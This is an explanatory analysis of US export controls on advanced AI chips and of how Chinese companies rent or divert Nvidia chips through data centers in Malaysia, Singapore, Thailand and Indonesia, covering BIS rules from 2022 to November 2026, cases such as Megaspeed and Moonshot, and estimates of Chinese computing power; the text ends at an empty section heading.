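# Do tighter US chip controls on Southeast Asian data-center hubs work or backfire?

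## The dispute and the rules before November 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese AI companies have responded partly by using such chips abroad, and many rent them from data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (the hubs). On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, began requiring licenses for much of that rental business. Observers disagree about whether this will slow Chinese AI or do the United States more harm than good.

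Supporters of the rule say Southeast Asian data centers let Chinese companies get around export controls on chips. A company in Shenzhen could not freely import a rack of Nvidia's best processors, but it could log in to an identical rack in Malaysia and train the same model on it. If so, controlling shipments of the chips protects little without also controlling their use. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the change as a logical extension of existing law, because a Chinese company already needs a license to buy the chips, wherever it operates, and so should not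 be able to get the same computing power over a network.

Critics of tighter controls argue that closing the leak will hurt Washington more than the leak did. Operators in the hubs have built data centers partly for Chinese customers. If those customers leave, or if American chips become slow and uncertain to obtain, governments and operators there have a reason to buy from Huawei and work with Chinese cloud companies, which attach no American conditions. Huawei would gain buyers, and US officials would know less about computing power that had previously run on American hardware. In *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 박 (2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centers, with Malaysia hit hard. His prediction concerns lost business, and it would take separate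 evidence to show that this loss would lead operators to Huawei.

### The chips and the pull of the region

Here, "advanced AI chip" means a processor for training or running AI models that is powerful enough to need a US export license for some destinations. Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of data while an optimization algorithm adjusts it to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model for users. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold has been 4,800 since 2023. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, and its H100, from 2022, about 15,800. Regulators can add up the TPP of individual chips to describe a whole data center, or a country's entire imports, with one figure.

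A single chip is nearly useless for building a leading model. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in work of this kind, so one chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Sixteen thousand of them, which is about the number Meta used, could finish in ten or eleven weeks. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another all the while, over very fast links, so they normally stand together in one data center or in a few closely connected ones. A thousand chips scattered among small buyers are therefore worth much less to an AI developer than a thousand in a single cluster, and big clusters are what cloud operators rent out. (A cloud operator, here, is a company that rents out computing power on chips it controls, as distinct from a landlord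 that only leases building space and electricity.)

The hubs offered clusters close to China but outside the US license requirements that applied to China. Until November 2026, a cloud operator in any of the four countries could import advanced AI chips without a US license if it had no Chinese parent. Large American companies were also building there. Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), a Bloomberg story, named Oracle among the companies investing aggressively in Malaysian data centers and cited trade data showing a surge in chip shipments to the country.

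US officials had two worries about those shipments, diversion and remote access. Diversion, which is illegal, means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed, for instance by trucking servers out of a Malaysian warehouse and on to China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence" of diversion, although Singaporean prosecutors had by then charged three men with defrauding customers about the final destination of AI servers shipped to Malaysia. Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. It was mostly legal, and better policing of warehouses would not have stopped it.

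### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

Two imaginary buyers in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, illustrate the sequence. One is a Malaysian-owned cloud operator, and the other is the local subsidiary of a Chinese internet company.

BIS issued the original controls on October 7, 2022. They created new legal categories for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them, required licenses to send these to China, and added restrictions on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS (2023) explained that the chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on them could improve all of these. The agency had put the controls into force before taking public comments because, it said, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.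 The controls affected the hubs indirectly. The chip controls depended on where the goods were going, and Johor is not in China, so in general neither buyer needed a license, and the subsidiary could order chips that its parent could no longer import.

The next round, in force from November 17, 2023, closed that route. BIS extended the license requirement to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applied wherever the company operated. At the same time, BIS widened the "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology and so can cover a sale in Malaysia of a chip made in Taiwan. The subsidiary in Johor now needed a license and had little hope of getting one. A Malaysian-owned operator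 could still buy the chips and was free to rent them to the subsidiary, which gave Chinese companies in the region a good reason to rent.

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, but not to any of the four hubs. Free Malaysia Today described the aim as dealing with smuggling and giving Washington more visibility into key markets. By then, BIS had already heard the argument that controls could backfire. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 controls were too broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and that it meant to keep its controls as focused as possible.

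Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that the controls would be updated at least once a year. But in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which went much further than earlier rules. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explained that the most powerful chips would need a license for every destination from May 15, 2025. The rule also added controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

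The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could import chips with few or no restrictions. China, the other embargoed countries, and their companies abroad remained barred. Everyone else, including all four hubs, fell in between. Exports to this middle tier required licenses, with some conditional exceptions, and each country had a default ceiling of 790 million TPP (Mayer Brown, 2025). An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the ceiling allowed a whole country about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or roughly three clusters of the size Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Malaysian-owned operator would have needed American permission for the first time, and would have competed with other operators in the same country for a share of the national quota.

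In the week the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, its reasons included the burden on industry and the diplomatic resentment of trading partners relegated to "second-tier" status. The hubs were among those partners. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or indication of its contents.

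On July 4, 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) described a partial replacement, a draft Commerce Department rule that would restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Its unnamed sources said the text could still change, and the department did not comment. Companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping without a license for some months, and further exemptions would have protected the region's packaging plants, on which chipmakers rely. The draft was aimed at smuggling. It left open what security conditions should apply to American chips in foreign data centers, and by all accounts it did not cover rentals. BIS did not adopt it at the time. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted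 on June 5, 2026 that no replacement rule had yet appeared. Licensing by destination returned only in November 2026, with Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil added.

The May 2025 announcement created confusion about the rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips from its own paragraph in the regulations into the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters test still applied, and Crowell & Moring described real uncertainty in the trade. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese companies' foreign units buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses, and also reported that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Eighteen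 months looks too long, because the clarification that ended the argument came only about twelve and a half months after the announcement and about sixteen and a half months after the AI Diffusion Rule was published. The legal dispute does not settle how many chips were sold because of the confusion.

On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test had remained in force everywhere outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The subsidiary in Johor had needed a license since 2023, but the Malaysian-owned operator did not need one. Until further notice, the guidance also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt observed that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long this reprieve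 would last. They also noted that on May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. They expected the decision to have little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

By then Washington was also loosening some rules while clarifying others. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register introduced case-by-case licensing for some chip sales to China itself.

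### Why renting stayed legal

None of these measures contained a general ban on renting advanced AI chips to a Chinese company. The reason goes back to a letter of January 13, 2009, thirteen years before the first chip controls. A company had asked BIS whether selling computing capacity over the internet, for storing data or running set programs, fell under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS enforces. BIS (2009) answered that the service did not, because an export involves sending something and a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

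BIS gave two other answers in the letter that proved important. The provider does not count as the exporter when a customer carries the results of a computation across a border, because the customer receives the main benefit. The provider also need not ask about a customer's nationality, because the service lies outside the regulations. But software or technical instructions that the provider sends along can themselves be exports, and an American provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

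On November 13, 2014, BIS returned to the point when asked about online stores whose customers use an application in the cloud instead of downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) relied on the 2009 letter and concluded that no export of software takes place, though there might be an export of technology. DeButts (2014) counted it as the agency's third opinion on cloud services. The opinion is narrower than later summaries suggest, since it concerns access to software on a server in the United States and not the rental of processors. The 2009 letter is the one that bears directly on a cluster in Johor, but it ends with a warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS wrote that letter with open-source tools and shared servers in mind, and had not been asked about ten thousand chips reserved for one Chinese customer.

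A chip bound for Johor involved two transactions, the sale of the hardware to a cloud operator and the later sale of computing time. The regulations covered the hardware sale, but in practice it needed no license as long as the operator was not Chinese-owned and the destination was not on the list. They generally did not cover the sale of computing time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the legality of remote access before November 2026 to the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

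There was one real limit, and it depended on what an AI model was for. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) warned that a license might be necessary where a supplier knew that a model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered both selling chips to a foreign cloud operator that would train such a model for a Chinese-headquartered customer and turning chips already in place over to that use. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of organizations that cannot receive controlled goods without a license, even if they had broken no rule. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and suppliers may not deliberately avoid finding out. The limit did not apply to a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot, and a cloud operator often cannot see what its customers run, as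 the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 had pointed out.

A court may yet be asked to decide whether every past rental was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes assertions in the text of the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers as significant but contestable.

### What would count as helping, and as backfiring

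BIS says its purpose is to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train and run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. The military benefit is hard to observe from outside, but computing power is easier to observe. The test here is therefore whether the controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power for frontier training (training the most capable models of the day) for long enough to matter.

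Suppose Chinese developers lose an amount L of computing power in the hubs and, after t months, have replaced R(t) of it with Chinese-made chips, rentals in other countries, licensed imports or smuggled chips. The effect at that point is L − R(t), so even a large loss matters little if developers replace it quickly. How much the remaining loss matters depends on its size relative to the developers' other computing power for training, and on whether it lasts longer than it takes to build one generation of models. Losing chips used for inference can also reduce training, because a developer may have to serve its users from chips in China that it would otherwise have used for training.

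"Backfire" covers three outcomes, though people who use the word often mean only one. One is that hubs might adopt Chinese technology, with governments or operators buying Huawei chips or Chinese cloud services because of the controls. Orders and installed machines would be good evidence of this. A minister's complaint is weak evidence, and an empty data center loses money for its owner but isn't a sale for Huawei. The US interest is commercial as well as strategic. Free Malaysia Today reported that US policymakers want other countries to build on American technology before China has a compelling alternative to sell.

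The controls might also make China self-reliant sooner. Developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips have to use domestic ones, and their money and engineering effort would then go into improving Chinese hardware and the software that runs on it. Beijing was pursuing its own chips long before November 2026, so the controls backfire in this way only to the extent that they speed up what was going to happen anyway.

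Finally, Washington might lose information and leverage. While Chinese companies rent American chips from operators in Malaysia, the sellers have sales records, the operators have customer lists, and BIS can threaten to cut off supply. If the same work moves to Chinese chips, or to intermediaries who hide their customers, American officials know less about it and have less to threaten with. This can happen even if no hub government signs a contract with Huawei, and even while the controls reduce the computing power available for Chinese training.

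## How Chinese companies reach American chips in the region

Chinese companies have gained access to advanced AI chips through the hubs in three ways. Some rent them from independent cloud operators with many kinds of customers, while others rent from operators that depend largely on one Chinese customer. A third group uses chips that have been diverted to China.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who uses them | What the chip seller can see | Legal before November 2026? |
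|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from an independent operator | A large cloud operator such as Oracle | A Chinese company, over a network | The operator and its orders, but not the work its customers run | Generally yes |
| Renting from an operator tied to its customer | A smaller operator that depends on one Chinese company | That company, over a network | The operator and its sudden growth, but not always who is paying for it | Generally yes, if the operator had no Chinese parent |
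| Diversion | The declared buyer at first, then whoever receives the chips | Companies in China, on site | A sale that looks ordinary until someone checks where the machines are | No |

### Renting from an independent operator

The largest known arrangement in the region is between ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and Oracle, the American software and cloud company. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks data centers site by site, and they estimated that the biggest cluster the two companies share would reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year and possibly 2,000 by 2028. They wrote more cautiously that most of what Oracle runs in Southeast Asia is "widely believed" to go to ByteDance.

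The chips pass through several companies before ByteDance uses them. Nvidia's chips go into servers that the manufacturer Foxconn builds for Oracle. Oracle owns the servers but leases the buildings, and one of its main landlords in the region is DayOne, known until January 2025 as GDS International. ByteDance's engineers use the servers over a network and never take possession of the hardware. The same arrangement was due to spread to Indonesia. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) described a deal that would make Oracle the only tenant of DayOne sites on the island of Batam, with capacity of at least 120 megawatts.

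ByteDance is also DayOne's largest direct customer, ahead of Oracle. Since 2023 ByteDance has needed a US license to install its own advanced AI chips, so a ByteDance lease is not evidence that the building contains American chips. Finding the chips doesn't identify their owner either. The research institute Epoch AI used satellite and drone images and company disclosures to estimate that one DayOne campus in Johor uses H100s and newer B300s and draws 473 megawatts, but its *DayOne Nusajaya* lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

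Oracle knows which company signed the contract and, as an American company, has to answer to BIS. The public often learns much less. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, described a five-year agreement for the Chinese internet company Tencent to use about 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers, or roughly $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put the price 43 percent below the standard rate for an H100 and noted that neither company had said which chips Tencent was getting. The discount could reflect the size of the order. It could also reflect older and weaker chips, in which case 100,000 of them would be much less useful for training.

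Smaller Chinese companies have also rented chips. INF Tech rented about 2,300 (roughly 32 racks of 72) from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, through a data center in Indonesia, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, an article by the data-center services company Introl. By TPP, they would match more than 5,000 H100s, about a third of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1. A company could train a useful specialized model on them, though hardly one of the most capable models of 2026.

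In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described rentals like these as neither secret nor illegal under the law at the time. It found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's coming capacity on contracts of five to seven years, so an operator could sign a Chinese customer before it had the chips. Carnegie also counted, beyond the internet companies, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. It also described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese operator, so this route was not limited to the hubs.

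Renting could still break the law in some cases. The Chinese business magazine Caijing, in an August 2026 article republished by Wallstreetcn as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, warned of three: a company on the Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions list might rent without permission, a customer might lie to the operator about who controlled it, or someone might move the chips to China. The Entity List warning is more debatable than the other two, because that list restricts goods, software and technology, and BIS's 2009 letter had placed computing services outside the regulations.

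### Renting from an operator tied to its customer

Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company founded in late 2023, had about $100 million of hardware when journalists learned that it planned to install $2.5 billion more in Malaysia for ByteDance. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which follows a March 2026 Wall Street Journal story, Aolani would buy 500 racks from the server maker Aivres, each with 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Aolani would own and run all 36,000 chips, and ByteDance would use them for research and development. The cluster's total processing performance (TPP) would equal that of more than 80,000 H100s, or five times what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

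Aolani had been leasing H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, and Tom's Hardware thought it highly likely that the company existed mainly to serve ByteDance. The first payments for the new racks had reportedly been made, but it was unclear who was financing the purchase. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

This arrangement does not make ByteDance the owner of Aolani, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands. The 2023 headquarters test considered only who owned the buyer, not how much of its business came from one customer. An operator without a Chinese parent could therefore order chips for a single Chinese company and give it use of the whole cluster for years. Such a deal would give ByteDance most of the practical benefits of owning the cluster. ByteDance could not have bought the same chips for use in China. The Decoder's *Bytedance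 secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reported that even the Trump administration's relaxed rules on sales to China excluded them.

Nvidia defended the arrangement. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules allow such clouds "by design", and that Nvidia's field, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives any products. Nvidia is unlikely to have overlooked a customer that wanted to grow 25-fold. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Nvidia also asks its partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Aolani would struggle to meet that limit if ByteDance took the entire cluster, which would make up about 96 percent of Aolani's hardware by value, though the limit may be newer than the deal. Malaysian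 regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users, so they would not have shown who was using the cluster.

### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of breaking US export rules. The week before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that did well at coding and reasoning. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that Moonshot had obtained servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a later, more powerful chip in the Blackwell family.

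Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers without a license and of using GB300s in Thailand. If Moonshot acquired the servers without a license, that was illegal wherever they were located, because the company has its headquarters in China. If a Thai operator with no Chinese parent bought the chips openly and rented them to Moonshot, then Moonshot did what ByteDance and Tencent did, which was generally lawful. In the remarks Stan quotes, Kratsios did not name an operator or say how many chips were involved, and he described their use for training only as likely. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also reported that the US position covered both purchased systems and time rented on foreign clouds.

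Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. About a week later, the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) noted that the two companies had still not addressed the chip allegations in public. On July 23, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded with a statement, reproduced by Wallstreetcn, that credited China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation and objected to the politicization of technology and trade. It did not mention servers in Thailand. According to the same Wallstreetcn article, foreign media were reporting by August 7 that BIS's enforcement staff had begun a special review of Chinese companies' access to chips through third countries, which for the first time covered rentals as well as smuggling.

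Later reporting makes it more plausible that Moonshot rented in the region, though it concerns Indonesia and doesn't establish what happened in Thailand. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two people who said that the company dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center the same week BIS announced its November 2026 rule. If Moonshot cancelled because of the rule, it was presumably relying on the old law.

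### Diversion to China

Diversion begins with a sale that may look ordinary. A company outside China orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. The servers then go to China without the required license, and companies there run them as if they had bought them directly. The seller has a record of the first sale but knows little about what happens afterward, unless someone inspects the site and finds the servers missing. Billing records are of limited help because chips are often shipped somewhere other than the billing address. Nvidia has said that customers in Singapore account for a large share of its billing but that more than 99 percent of that hardware goes elsewhere, which is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

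The amounts appear to be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative journalism that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI also estimated the true total. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both figures cover diversion to China from anywhere in the world, so the Southeast Asian hubs' share could be much smaller.

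Some of the diverted chips seem to end up on a rental market inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make about 256 in all. That is enough for experiments or for serving some users but far too few to train a model the size of Kimi K3, so even if the documents are genuine, they do not explain how Moonshot trained it.

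### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded by Alice Huang in 2023, is the best-known suspected case of chip diversion through the hubs. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed says its business is renting out computing power for AI, which it could legally do for Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also helped move Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal. The orders Nvidia received could look the same in both cases.

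The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, when Commerce Department staff noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible diversion, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a digest of news reports. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, US and Singaporean officials visited a site together to check how the company was using its chips, and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

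Singapore investigated Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025. On November 12, 2026, its authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Malaysia has also been looking into the matter. According to Teoh, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on November 10 that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or foreign request. Three days later, his ministry denied having cleared anyone and said it was checking with customs whether chips imported into Malaysia had left the country. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025.

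On November 23, 2026, BIS filed its decision to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, with publication in the Federal Register scheduled for November 25. The listing covers seven companies, three each in Malaysia and Singapore and one in Thailand. Suppliers need a license to send them anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason as the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips.

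BIS needs to show only risk to list a company, and its notice does not state that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It describes its business as lawful and says its founder, Alice Huang, left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The American and Singaporean investigations were both still open on the day of the listing (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Four days later, Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Even if the report is correct, it would take shipping or serial-number records to show whether the chips had ever belonged to Megaspeed.

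The case also helps explain the timing of the November 2026 rule. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, whom news reports described as a suspected Chinese spy. China called the spying claims groundless. Before he resigned, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Data centres in S-E Asia could be the first to feel heat* that the affair had raised the odds of a clampdown on the region. BIS announced the rule on November 16. A week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, and the US blacklisted Megaspeed within hours, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). However, Washington had been interested in remote access since well before the scandal. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to bring it under export controls, and BIS had begun reviewing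 rentals by August.

### Training abroad and running inference at home

Many Chinese AI companies divide their work between the hubs and China. People in the data-center business told Caijing that the usual compromise is *waixun neitui* (外训内推), or "train abroad, infer at home". A company trains its model on rented American chips in Southeast Asia, copies the finished model back to China and serves Chinese users from data centers there. TechSpot named Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao among the models involved in the move offshore.

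Training abroad and running inference in China suits the two kinds of work. Training needs one large cluster, but no user is waiting for a reply, so the cluster can be in another country. Inference can run on many separate groups of weaker chips, preferably near users. Experts in the Caijing article said that China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing power but a persistent shortage of the high-end power that very large models need. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) described the same pattern, with Chinese-made chips handling inference later on. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* noted that Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, which also encourages this division.

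A Chinese company can easily bring home a model it trained in Malaysia. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. It would fit on a single large disk, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it to China in about 40 minutes. The chips stay in Malaysia, and under BIS's 2009 letter the operator was not the exporter of what its customer computed and took away. Once the copy arrives, cutting off the Malaysian cluster can hinder only the company's next model, because the current one is already in use in China.

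Chinese companies use some of the chips they rent in the hubs for work other than training models. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, pointed out that Malaysian data centers also run social media and e-commerce services, and ByteDance has a large business outside China to support. Companies can use the same rack to train a model one month and recommend videos the next, so the number of chips they rent gives only an upper limit on how much training they do there.

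## How much Chinese computing power runs in the region

No public register records how many chips Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia. Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users, and American cloud companies do not publish their customer lists. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese-headquartered customers, and none would tell him. The US government was also slow to investigate. BIS was still mapping Chinese companies' rentals in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

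All the published figures are therefore estimates. Together they suggest that Southeast Asia had roughly 15 to 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies in 2026. The region's share of these companies' most demanding training was probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

### What Chinese companies own and what they rent

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published Zakaria's count in spring 2026. He converted each type of chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then added up four sources.

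| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The medians for the four sources add up to about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips are the largest source, at 36 percent of the total, and the one Zakaria is least sure about. He gave each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, which was narrow where the number of chips was confirmed, as with INF Tech, and wide for the cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share in Johor. He added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, then used a computer to draw random values from all the ranges repeatedly and calculate the totals. The results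 depend heavily on the ranges he chose. In a similar simulation of smuggling, news of a single $2.6 billion scheme raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

A total in H100-equivalents is a better guide to how much training a country can do than to how many users it can serve. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but a lot of fast memory. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference (running trained models for users).

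His count is 1.8 million without the rentals. Other figures for chips inside China are roughly similar. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents or about a third of China's computing power, implies a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, according to the Caijing article on Wallstreetcn. That would equal about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones.

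The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk ran a second one under the same title, in which Nick Corvino approached the question from the other side. He estimated how many chips China needs for the work it is known to do:

1. Inference of every kind, from chatbots to video recommendations, needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Chips installed for inference are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
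3. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all China's chips are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives about 2.8 million.

The two totals agree almost exactly, but this confirms less than it seems to. Corvino took the 20 percent from conversations and from the range others commonly propose. At 30 percent his total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it rises to 5.6 million. He also describes his total as chips China has bought, while more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total belong to someone else. Zakaria places 1.8 million chips in China, well below Corvino's 2.8 million.

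*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 22, 2026) puts the rentals alone at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power left 16 million, and excluding data centers reserved for American frontier labs left 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to about 9 million that anyone might in principle rent.

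King thinks the figure is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. That seems right, since the upper bound would give Chinese companies nearly half of the chips sold. The lower bound is also not far from Zakaria's 1 million, though both rely on much of the same reporting. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, gave a similar figure of 1 million for 2026, citing the South China Morning Post, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The article appeared three weeks before BIS announced the November 2026 rule, so the forecast shows what people expected without it.

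### The region's share of the total

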